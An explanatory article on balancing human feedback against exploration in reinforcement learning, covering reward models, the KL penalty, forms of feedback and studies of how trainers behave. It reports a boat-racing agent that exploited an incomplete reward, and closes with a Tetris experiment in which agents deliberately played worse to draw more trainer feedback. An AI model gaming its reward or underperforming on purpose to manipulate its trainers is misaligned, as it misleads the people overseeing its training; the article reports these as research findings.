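# Balancing human feedback against an agent's own exploration in reinforcement learning, and why good feedback is hard to collect

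## Human feedback, exploration and why they compete

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from the results of its own actions. After acting, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. In classic reinforcement learning, a designer writes the formula for the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead watch the agent's behaviour or read its answers, and approve, score or compare them. RLHF suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify, and it helped turn large language models into the assistants that the public now uses. But an agent has to try new behaviour to improve, and a person may have to judge that behaviour before anyone knows whether it is an improvement.

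### A robot with two routes

For example, a hospital robot might carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. The state is the situation in which it has to choose, here a junction outside the pharmacy. It has two actions, taking the corridor or taking the courtyard. Its policy is its rule for choosing, often a probability for each action in each state, such as taking the corridor nine times in ten. The reward is minus the trip time in minutes. The corridor always takes 6 minutes. The courtyard takes 3, or 10 on the one day in five when the gate is locked. It averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 minutes, so it is the better route.

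A reward is what the agent receives for one step, while the value of a choice is the total reward the agent can expect from that choice onwards, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. If the courtyard ramp drained the battery and delayed the next delivery, the reward for today's trip would stay the same, but the value of choosing the courtyard would fall.

Suppose the robot's first courtyard trip falls on a day when the gate is locked, so it records −10 for the courtyard against −6 for the corridor. If it only exploits, meaning it always takes the action that looks best so far, it will never enter the courtyard again. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, likens this greedy approach to always following the same route to the supermarket. Exploration means trying actions whose worth is uncertain to learn about them. The robot loses reward whenever the uncertain action turns out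 worse, but it also loses reward if it explores too little. If it stays in the corridor, it loses 1.6 minutes per delivery on average, or 160 minutes over a hundred deliveries. Such a loss is called regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. The exploration-exploitation dilemma is how to divide trials between exploration and exploitation.

The simplest way to explore is to sometimes act at random. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with a small probability ε it picks a different one at random. With ε = 0.1, the robot would take the route with the lower estimate on one delivery in ten, even long after it had learnt which route was faster.

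A second approach is optimism about uncertain actions. The agent adds a bonus to its estimate of each action's value, with larger bonuses for actions it has tried less often, and takes the action with the highest sum. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, the bonus is √(2 log t / N), where t is the total number of trials and N is the number of trials of that action. With this bonus, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of trials, while under ε-greedy it grows linearly. The theory behind such bonuses assumes independent samples, which are rare in reinforcement learning according to the textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation*.

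The agent can also sample from its beliefs, a method known as Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over how good each action might be, draws one guess for each action, and takes the action with the best guess. A route it knows little about will sometimes get the highest guess, so the agent will sometimes try it. As evidence accumulates, the guesses settle near the true averages and the agent stops choosing the worse route.

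All of these rules assume that a reward follows every trial at no extra cost.

### Putting people in place of the reward formula

For many tasks, nobody can write an adequate reward formula. One based on minutes per delivery doesn't measure whether the robot startles patients. An agent that optimises an incomplete reward will exploit whatever the designer forgot. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) describe a boat-racing agent that earned its highest reward by hitting special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish.

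One remedy is live feedback. A person, called the trainer, watches the agent act and presses a button or says "yes" or "no" after behaviour they like or dislike. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects, and so can judge it within moments. By contrast, when a reward comes only at the end of a long task, the agent has to work out which of its many actions earned it. But live feedback requires a person to be present, and nobody can label every action of an agent that acts several times a second.

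In the other common arrangement, raters, usually paid, judge recorded behaviour or written answers afterwards. Most often they see two and pick the better one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that systems seldom ask people to reward every action because it takes too much effort, learning has to wait for the person, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. Choosing between two behaviours avoids much of this, though Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider it a very limited form of feedback compared with the many ways people communicate what they want. One unit of human judgement, whatever its form, is called a label.

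A choice between A and B is not yet a reward. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each behaviour has a hidden reward r and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A's hidden reward is one point higher than B's, the chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. With equal rewards it is 50%. Under this formula, raters sometimes pick the behaviour with the lower reward, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close. To learn the hidden rewards, developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, that predicts a behaviour's reward. They adjust it until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula. This method treats all disagreement as noise around a single scale. If half the patients want a silent robot and half want one that announces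 itself, the fitted model will rate the two about equally, even though every patient prefers one of them.

### The RLHF loop

For a language model the state is the prompt, and the action is the whole answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that in the standard setup the answer does not determine the next prompt, so each answer is a complete episode. Exploration here mostly means sampling varied answers to the same prompt. The loop has four steps:

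1. Developers start from a policy that can already do the task passably, in this case a language model trained on examples of good answers, and have it produce two or more answers to each prompt.
2. Raters compare the answers and say which is better.
3. Developers train a reward model on these labels.
4. The policy produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.

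In offline RLHF, people label answers from a fixed policy once, and the process ends after the fourth step. In online RLHF, the process returns to the first step with the updated policy, and people label its new answers. Agents that learn games or robot control often start from random behaviour instead, and alternate between learning the reward and learning to act. Lambert reports that OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT in 2022 and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

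The penalty in the fourth step is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training maximises

average predicted reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the reference policy is the model from which RLHF started and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective takes the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. With β = 2 the best policy picks the better answer about 62% of the time; with β = 0.1 it picks it practically always.

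The penalty helps preserve the useful abilities a language model has before RLHF. It also limits overoptimisation: because the reward model only approximates human judgement, pushing its score too high can make the answers worse. But the same multiplication means that an answer the reference policy almost never gives will stay rare unless its predicted reward is very high, so a strong penalty suppresses good unfamiliar behaviour as well as bad.

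### Where feedback and exploration conflict

Labels cover only behaviour that somebody has already seen. An ordinary reward formula gives the right reward by definition for anything the agent does, but a reward model's score is a guess outside the labelled behaviour. If raters have compared only corridor trips with courtyard trips, and the robot then finds a way through the loading dock, the model will score the loading dock by its resemblance to the other two. Too high a score draws the robot there for no good reason, and too low a score keeps it away from what may be the best route. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a new version of the exploration-exploitation dilemma. The agent may have to visit situations that are probably bad, because labels there would improve the reward model, when it could be practising what already looks good. Most systems do not make such visits on purpose,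 and draw their questions for raters from whatever behaviour the agent produced for its own training.

Human attention is also scarcer than computer time. A simulator can run the millions of trials that basic reinforcement learning methods can need, but a person cannot judge that many. Noise in people's judgments means that each comparison needs several raters. If two behaviours are one point apart under the Bradley-Terry model, each rater picks the better one 73% of the time, and it takes eleven independent raters for the majority to be right 95% of the time on that pair alone. Random deviation therefore looks wasteful, since a rater could have dismissed much of the resulting behaviour in advance. Money is also a limit, and according to Lambert, many open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of collecting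 feedback from people may explain why so many studies test new methods with simulated raters, which are programs that stand in for people. Results from such studies need some care, because a program does not tire or lose interest as a person does.

Early feedback can also stop exploration. If a trainer says "good" the first time the robot takes the corridor, the robot learns nothing about the courtyard, but if it is greedy it will now keep to the corridor, and each further "good" will reinforce the habit. Early disapproval can do more lasting damage. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that when a trainer marks an action as "bad", some algorithms generally remove it from the options in that state. If the trainer gave that label because a gate happened to be locked, the robot would lose the faster route, and even random deviation would not bring it back. Something similar can happen in online RLHF.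 If the first batch of labels favours long answers, the policy learns to write long answers, and raters then have few short ones to choose from in the next batch.

### Where they help each other

Feedback can also make exploration safer and less wasteful. Knox and Stone give the example of an autonomous car, which should not have to crash into road barriers to learn to drive. People know a good deal about which trials are pointless or dangerous, and can tell the agent before it tries them. They can do this even for tasks they can't perform themselves, such as piloting a helicopter, as long as they can tell good performance from bad.

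Disapproval can cause exploration. Knox and Stone's agents always took the action they predicted the trainer would approve of most, with no random deviation, and this was enough in both tasks they tested. When a trainer punishes an unwanted action, its predicted approval eventually drops below that of some alternative, and the agent tries the alternative. But Knox and Stone say the agent needs another way to explore if the trainer is unaware of some actions or cannot judge their worth.

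Users can also guide exploration more directly. In some of the systems that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi survey, the user points at an object on the screen and the agent explores how to reach it. They cite evidence that this is the most natural form of interactive training and needs the fewest trials. Metz and colleagues consider human guidance most useful in very large environments and when an agent is stuck on a mediocre solution. Such direct guidance assumes that the user already knows at least one nearly optimal way to do the task. If nobody does, guiding the agent towards familiar approaches may lead it away from the best solution.

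### From game characters to language models

Early systems learnt live from people who were mostly playing. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a software character in LambdaMOO, an online text-based community, that adjusted its behaviour to rewards and punishments from other users. Over five months, 254 people gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg, 2002) borrowed from animal training, and around the same time researchers taught tricks to robotic and simulated dogs by "clicker training", which uses only positive signals. Knox and Stone later observed that nobody had measured the dogs' performance against an explicit standard. In *TAMER* (2008), they did use such a standard, and reported that a human-trained agent cleared more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game, ten times faster than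 the best agents that learnt alone.

Learning from comparisons came a little later. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups, led by Akrour and by Cheng, that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks to train agents on Atari video games. People chose between short clips of play while a reward model learnt from their choices. Researchers first applied the method to language models in 2019, and then to summarising text, answering questions using a web browser and following instructions. InstructGPT established the standard procedure in 2022, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, changing the data collection slightly.

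Since then RLHF has become one of several training stages. Developers of leading models now run many rounds of training, and an increasing share of the reinforcement learning bases rewards on checks that a program can make, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. According to Lambert, developers now use preference training mainly for style and other qualities that people recognise but find hard to quantify.

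## Choosing what kind of judgement to ask for

The main kinds of feedback people can give an agent are, roughly in order of increasing effort, a right/wrong label, a numerical score, a choice between two behaviours, a ranking of several, advice or a correction, and a demonstration. Labels, scores, choices and rankings evaluate what the agent has done, while advice and demonstrations instruct it. Metz and colleagues note that evaluators see only the behaviour the agent's own policy produces, whereas a demonstration or a general rule can concern situations the agent has never reached. For example, a porter can tell the hospital robot to use the loading dock even if it has never gone there and so has no behaviour there to evaluate.

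### How much a label can carry

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a right/wrong label is correct with probability p, whichever answer is true, it carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A label that is right 90% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits of information, one that is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits, and one chosen by a coin toss carries none. So an agent needs four or five labels at 70% accuracy to get as much information as one label at 90% provides.

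Richer answers can carry more information. A perfect ranking of four trips carries log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. But a ranking is also harder to get right. If a person gives the correct order only half the time, and all the wrong orders are equally likely, the ranking carries 1.3 bits. Real mistakes probably lose less information than that, since most of them would swap two trips of similar quality.

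The table gives the limits for answers without errors.

| Judgement | Example | Limit | Can it teach behaviour better than the person's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "Good" after the robot enters the courtyard | 1 bit | Yes, if the person recognises good behaviour |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 7 for a trip | 3.5 bits | Yes, on the same condition |
| Choice between two | The courtyard trip over the corridor trip | 1 bit | Yes, on the same condition |
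| Ranking of four | Four trips in order | 4.6 bits | Yes, on the same condition |
| Advice or correction | "Turn left", out of eight possible actions | 3 bits | Only if the agent improves on the advice |
| Demonstration | Steering the robot for ten steps, with eight actions at each | 30 bits | Not if the agent only copies it |

An agent that learns from evaluation has to find good behaviour by its own exploration before anyone can approve of it, but it may find something the evaluator would never have thought of. Instruction saves much of that exploration, but the agent then starts from what the instructor already knows.

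### Right or wrong, or a score

A right/wrong label takes one key press, but it does not show which other action would have been better or how serious a mistake was. A score can show how serious a mistake was, but people may use the scale differently from one another and from one hour to the next.

In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared how consistently people give good-or-bad judgements and numerical scores on a simple task. They showed 90 crowdworkers three-second clips of a robot arm reaching for a button. Half marked each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Each person judged 200 clips, without being told that the second hundred repeated the first. Workers who chose between good and bad gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. Scorers repeated their exact number only 25.2% of the time, but 58.2% of their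 scores came within one point of the earlier score and 77.7% within two, so the two groups were about equally consistent if a two-point difference counts as agreement.

Two points is a wide tolerance on a 0-to-10 scale, but random scores would have agreed less often. Scores spread evenly at random would fall within two points of each other about 40% of the time, while random good/bad labels would match 50% of the time. A single score that is reliable only to within two points can separate little more than two levels of quality. The good/bad labels were noisy too. If each worker was equally accurate both times and made independent mistakes, 76.3% agreement means that about 86% of the labels were right, which gives 0.42 bits per label. This figure would be lower if workers made some of the same mistakes both times.

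Scoring took only slightly longer than labelling. The whole study took 29 minutes 56 seconds on average with scores and 29 minutes 22 seconds with good/bad labels. Whether the scores helped depended on how the agent used them. Yu and colleagues trained a separate agent on each person's feedback, using Knox and Stone's TAMER method, and ran it on the real robot. Agents that used each score minus five as the reward did slightly worse than agents trained on good/bad labels. Yu and colleagues then sorted each person's scores into a high group and a low group and gave more weight to scores that clearly belonged to one group. For someone who usually gives 8s, a 6 can then count as disapproval. Agents trained this way earned 4.2 points more than those trained on good/bad labels, on a task where returns could range from −50 to 14.

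People do not seem to mind giving scores, but they may rely on only a few of the levels a scale offers. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robot control and generally did not find it difficult. However, they used the ratings very unevenly, and some gave a particular rating to only one clip.

### Choosing between two behaviours

A rater comparing two behaviours does not have to decide what a score of 7 means. But the rater has to look at both behaviours to produce at most one bit of information, and somebody has to select pairs that are worth comparing. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this selection a key consideration in their review of 20 studies of robots that learn from people.

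A comparison also doesn't record how much better one behaviour was. Suppose raters compare a courtyard trip with a corridor trip every day and always prefer the faster one. The courtyard wins on the four days in five when the gate is open, so a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula scores it ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 points higher. That ranking is right if a locked gate makes the trip take 10 minutes, because the courtyard then averages 4.4 minutes and the corridor 6. If a locked gate made the trip take 30 minutes, the courtyard would average 8.4 minutes and be the worse route, but the raters would give the same answers. Comparisons also omit the raters' reasons. A rater may have preferred a trip because it was fast or because the robot kept away from a patient, and the reward model can separate the two only if it is trained on many other comparisons.

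Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the model people would prefer using only which answer won each comparison. They consider two language models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Two people who agree on the better answer to each prompt would produce identical labels, but they could want different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. How often people choose an answer doesn't show how much the choice matters, because nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice.

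Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that the loss can be large even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected online. They treat a language model as a set of strategies it has already learnt, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which question. Choosing a strategy then resembles an election in which each question is a voter. A strategy that is second best on every question may have the highest total value and still lose. In the worst case, any comparison-based method produces a model that falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. The loss on real tasks may be much smaller. Zhao and colleagues think the problem matters most for reasoning, where checking and retracing steps looks clumsy on easy questions but prevents serious failures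 on hard ones.

The obvious remedy is to ask raters how much better the preferred answer is. For over 25,000 pairs, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The raters did not have to pay, and naming an amount reportedly made each label take roughly 6–10% longer. In a small test with two models that differed on three prompts, training on the amounts favoured the rater's overall preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. In full training on the collected data, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Weighting each case by its stated amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on the amounts did better in cases that people cared about more and worse on differences of style.

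Cruder measures of strength have helped less. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on comparisons in which raters had marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these marks improved the score on a reward-model benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using agreement among four raters instead improved it by 3.0 points, but requires four labels per comparison. Response time did not help, perhaps because the raters also had to fill in categories and reasons. Stated strength can still identify the more dependable labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better".

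### Ranking several and picking the best

Once a person has looked at four behaviours, ranking them all gives more information than choosing between two of them. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the extra information is worth the extra time, using the task of teaching a program which words have positive and which have negative connotations. In the simplest version, the person labels one word. In a selection question, the person picks the most positive or most negative of several words and labels it. In a ranking question, the person orders all the words and marks where the positive ones end. The response times for selection and ranking came from 83 and 63 crowdworkers respectively, while simulated raters supplied the answers for the learning experiments. In every case, the program chose informative words to ask about.

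| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the dividing line | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking four words cut the number of answers by 85%, but each answer took longer. Multiplying the number of answers by the seconds per answer gives a time saving of only about 42%, slightly less than for picking one word. Picking one word gave the most information per second when there were three to choose from, while ranking kept improving up to ten words, the largest set tested. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that choosing questions by information per second cut learning time by more than 57% compared with single labels. With different assumed response times, the best question became a choice between two words.

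These savings may not carry over to agents. People can read ten words at a glance, but to rank ten robot trips they have to watch all ten and remember them. The simulated raters also never got tired. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave people 21 minutes with a tool for comparing groups of agent behaviours and 21 minutes with one for comparing pairs. The policies trained from group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, but the study was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

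### Advice, corrections and demonstrations

Advice tells the agent which action to take next, and a correction replaces an action it has just taken. If there are n possible actions, each piece of advice carries up to log₂ n bits. An adviser has to know what the agent should do, whereas an evaluator only has to recognise whether the agent did well. People may still be better at advising than evaluating, even though advising seems more demanding.

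Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared evaluative and informative advice from 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. The task was Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Ten students gave evaluative advice, agreeing or disagreeing with the car's last action, and ten gave informative advice, telling it to accelerate left or right. At each step they had half a second to press a key or do nothing, and they stopped when they thought the car had learnt or when they got tired of helping.

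The students who recommended actions were almost twice as accurate as the other group, measured against the known best policy, and this difference was very clear statistically. They also gave advice on more than twice as many steps and on almost twice as large a share of the steps available, though the difference in share could have been due to chance. Both groups were similarly content with how much they had taken part. The advisers' advantage did not come from a richer vocabulary, since they chose only between left and right and each message therefore carried at most one bit.

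Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay explains much of the gap. The best action in Mountain Car is usually the same from one step to the next, so "left" is still good advice if it arrives a step late. But an untrained car changes its actions almost at random, so a late "wrong" gets applied to a different action. The experimenters had also explained the solution to everyone beforehand. Advisers would probably lose some of their advantage on a task where the best action changes quickly or nobody knows the solution.

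A demonstration supplies a whole sequence of good actions, but giving one can be hard physical work. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared 12 people who answered preference questions about a robot with 12 people from an earlier study who had guided a robot by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the hand-guiding, and there was no evidence that the questions took more mental effort. Because the groups came from separate studies, other differences between them may have affected the result.

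An agent that only imitates will at best match its demonstrator. It can do better if it infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and then searches for a better way to achieve it. But demonstrations reveal only part of that goal. A porter who steers the robot from the pharmacy through the courtyard shows that this route is better than the others from there, but not how a good trip from the pharmacy compares with a good trip from the laboratory. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between any two behaviours can narrow down the reward further than demonstrations or corrections can, because demonstrations and corrections compare only behaviours with the same starting point. The proof is about how much error-free feedback could reveal in total, so a few demonstrations may still be more useful when a person has only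 an hour to give.

### Written critiques

A written comment can contain both a judgement and advice. "Too slow, and you blocked the lift" identifies the fault and implies the remedy, and the writer doesn't have to do the task. Such comments are hard to use for training because users want a good answer the first time and will not be there to criticise a draft.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two ways of training a language model with critiques written by an AI judge. In the first, the model answers a question, receives a critique and writes a second answer. If the second answer scores higher than the average of the model's first attempts, training makes the model more likely to give that answer when it sees only the original question. If it scores lower, training makes that answer less likely. In the second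 method, the model also learns to predict the critique. Both methods beat standard reinforcement learning on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Rewarding the model over both attempts mostly taught it to use critiques, and its first answers hardly improved.

Critiques help with exploration because they lead the model to answers it would rarely produce without them. On a hard problem, a comment that locates the mistake can make the next attempt succeed, while a "wrong" label leaves the model guessing. The judge in these experiments was a model, so it is still unknown how long people would take to write comments this good, or how often they would be right.

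## How people behave when they train an agent

A reward formula gives the same number whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state, but a trainer may not. A porter might praise the hospital robot on Monday for reaching the ward at all, say nothing on Friday because it now always does, and criticize it a week later for taking the slower route. The reward for the same trip depends on what the robot did before, what the porter expects of it and whether the porter is still watching.

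### Praise and hints

Most early systems treated a trainer's rewards like any other reward from the environment. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested that assumption with a video game in which a simulated robot learns to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them, moving the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Eighteen people trained the robot by sending rewards between −1 and 1 with the mouse, and all but one succeeded. They could give a general reward or click on an object to give a reward about it, but the learning algorithm treated both kinds alike. They trained for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task the robot could then do alone.

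On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so its progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Some said they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people stopped using punishment because the robot did not visibly react to it.

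Later studies found the same tendency, but its size varies a great deal. In *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), students who trained a Tetris agent gave more praise than punishment. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study at a science museum, recorded 107,395 positive and 99,702 negative responses, so only 52% were positive. In the virtual-reality experiment of Coroiu and colleagues, people's feedback on a workshop robot was 78% positive when they chose when to give it and 93% positive when the software prompted them. Some of that praise may have been deserved, since the robot could already navigate without collisions.

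Inflated feedback can keep a greedy agent on a route the trainer dislikes. Suppose the porter would honestly rate a corridor trip −0.2 but adds 0.5 to every rating to be encouraging, so the robot records 0.3. If the robot predicts zero for the untried courtyard, it stays in the corridor because 0.3 is higher. With the honest rating, it would have tried the courtyard next.

People also used rewards to tell the robot what to do next, even though the instructions described rewards as feedback. Thomaz and colleagues looked at moments when the robot faced a shelf with an empty bowl or tray on it. A positive reward for that bowl or tray could only be a hint to use it, and 15 of the 18 people gave such rewards. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object the robot had last used. An ordinary learning algorithm credits a reward to the agent's last action, so if the robot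 has just put down the spoon when the trainer rewards the bowl, it learns to put down the spoon.

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked how people would teach if nothing restricted them. Thirty-four people watched videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning, and wrote how they would help. Their 204 answers included praise and punishment, corrections, demonstrations and facts about the task, such as a map of the room. Some said they would deliberately hold back to let the robot learn by itself. The participants never taught a robot, and asking how they would help probably invites advice more than praise. Still, the answers suggest that the hints in the kitchen game were not an artifact of its interface.

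### How trainers adapt to the learner

The number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as they got used to training. In interviews, people said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even when the robot showed no immediate response. Many accurately described the robot as a learner that improved in jumps. Many also tried object rewards early on and dropped them after correctly noticing that they "did not seem to be working". But the algorithm would have benefited more from early rewards than from the ones people gave later, once they understood it.

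Trainers also compare behaviour with what came before. In a study by Hilpert and colleagues, some participants approved of a robot because its aim had improved, while others judged only whether it had done the task. A trainer who judges by progress may praise a clumsy push early in training and disapprove of the same push later. An algorithm that treats both responses as samples of one fixed reward will average them.

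Trainers adapt to the learning they think they see. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots, including some in which the robot did not learn from the teaching. Scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness were enough to make people exaggerate their actions, change their demonstrations and adjust their timing. Teachers can also miss real learning when a robot updates after every step but its behaviour has not yet changed enough to see.

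By contrast, whether people know they are teaching seems to matter little. Knox and colleagues had undergraduates judge a Tetris agent that used TAMER and so always took the action with the highest predicted approval. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and the agents trained on it played about equally well. On both measures, a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over a difference by a factor of more than four. Both groups were watching an agent that was learning, so they saw similar changes in its behaviour.

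A trainer's goal can also change. In the museum study, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained agents to play a version of *Super Mario Bros* for up to 15 minutes, and Li and colleagues analysed the data from 498 of them. Visitors pressed one button for approval and another for disapproval. The agents' scores rose quickly and then fell. Li and colleagues observed that trainers first taught Mario to run to the right, which was enough to finish the level and earn 100 points. The trainers then moved on to tricks such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points and required Mario to stop or turn back. This later feedback hurt the agents' scores, but it may have been right for the trainers' new goals.

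### Why feedback dries up

In every condition of the museum study, feedback became more frequent at first and then fell sharply. Earlier TAMER studies had found the same decline, but the opposite happened in the kitchen game. Several differences could explain the contrast. Kitchen trainers earned more if their robot did better and had no time limit, whereas museum visitors had at most 15 minutes and no such payment. Trainers also had little new to judge once a Mario agent had learnt to run to the right, while the kitchen robot still had steps of the recipe to learn.

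Silence is hard to interpret because a trainer may be satisfied, tired, distracted or holding back on purpose. The museum agents stopped learning until the next button press, so they kept any bad habit their trainer no longer bothered to punish. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), a survey, cites studies in which longer training tired people and reduced the amount and quality of their feedback. It also cites evidence that people tired less when the training was made more like a game.

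Prompting people is a simple way to get more feedback. Metz and colleagues think answering a request is quicker and easier than volunteering feedback, because a volunteer also has to notice when feedback would be useful. Coroiu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a study of 44 people who sorted crates in virtual reality while a robot moved crates around them. Twenty-three could open a feedback window at any time and say whether the robot was keeping enough distance. The other 21 saw the window after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt.

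Prompted participants gave 9.2 answers on average, while those who chose when to answer gave 5.2, and the two groups reported no clear difference in mental workload. But the volunteered answers were a much closer match to how safe people said they had felt. This may be because a robot can pass too close between two prompts and be at a safe distance when the next one appears. The study's design may have exaggerated the difference. The prompts arrived just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have put people in a favourable mood, and a safety stop prevented collisions, so the distance was always literally "sufficient".

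*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) collected feedback without button presses. Trainers moved the mouse pointer up and down a scale while they watched, so the agent received a value at every step. Fifty people with no experience of the method each trained agents for ten minutes per task, and a neural network then imitated each trainer's feedback for another ten minutes. Most earlier studies of live training had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. The method raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with standard reinforcement learning.

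Training a network to imitate the trainer's feedback saves the trainer effort, but it assumes that feedback depends only on the agent's state and action. Zhang and colleagues themselves note that people's criteria often change during training. A network that learns from the first ten minutes will keep applying the trainer's standards from that period, even if they have since changed. Continuous feedback also doesn't guarantee that the trainer is paying attention, since a pointer left in one place keeps producing values after the trainer looks away.

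Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from video of trainers' faces whether a button press was positive or negative. It was right 66% of the time in the basic condition, and 78% of the time for trainers who had been told, incorrectly, that the agent would also learn from their expressions and who could see how others in their group were doing. But the network only classified faces around the moments when people pressed a button, so the result does not show that faces could provide feedback during the long periods between presses, when a smile may have nothing to do with the agent.

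Even an attentive trainer responds late. TAMER can divide the credit for a button press among recent actions according to how long people usually take to react. Suppose the agent acts every 0.2 seconds and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The trainer could be responding to any of three actions, so each gets a third of the credit. If the agent was exploring at random and only one of the three was good, two-thirds of the praise goes to the wrong actions. Zhang and colleagues found it reasonable to assume one constant delay for the mouse pointer, and noted that studies with button presses have used inconsistent delays.

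### Acting worse to get more feedback

If trainers fall silent once an agent behaves well, the agent might get more feedback by behaving worse. Knox and colleagues tested this idea in a second Tetris experiment with three groups:

- For 19 people, the agent always placed the piece where it predicted the most approval.
- For 30 people, the agent made worse placements when the trainer's recent feedback became rarer. It ranked the possible placements by predicted approval and picked at random among the best, the second best, one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. Rarer feedback made the poor ones more likely.
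- For another 30 people, the agent also made worse placements, but it followed the feedback record of a trainer in the second group. This separated the effect of bad play from the effect of bad play that responds to the trainer.

Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, and the greedy agents, which always took the best-looking placement, learnt to play better than the agents in the other two groups. Knox and colleagues then compared only trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines, because an agent that already plays badly cannot visibly get worse. That left 10 people with responsive agents, 16 with greedy agents and 10 in the comparison group. Among these trainers, those with responsive agents gave the most feedback, but their lead over those with greedy agents was only marginally significant. Selecting people by their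 results can also create differences between groups. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that bad behaviour draws feedback, and better evidence that it harms learning.

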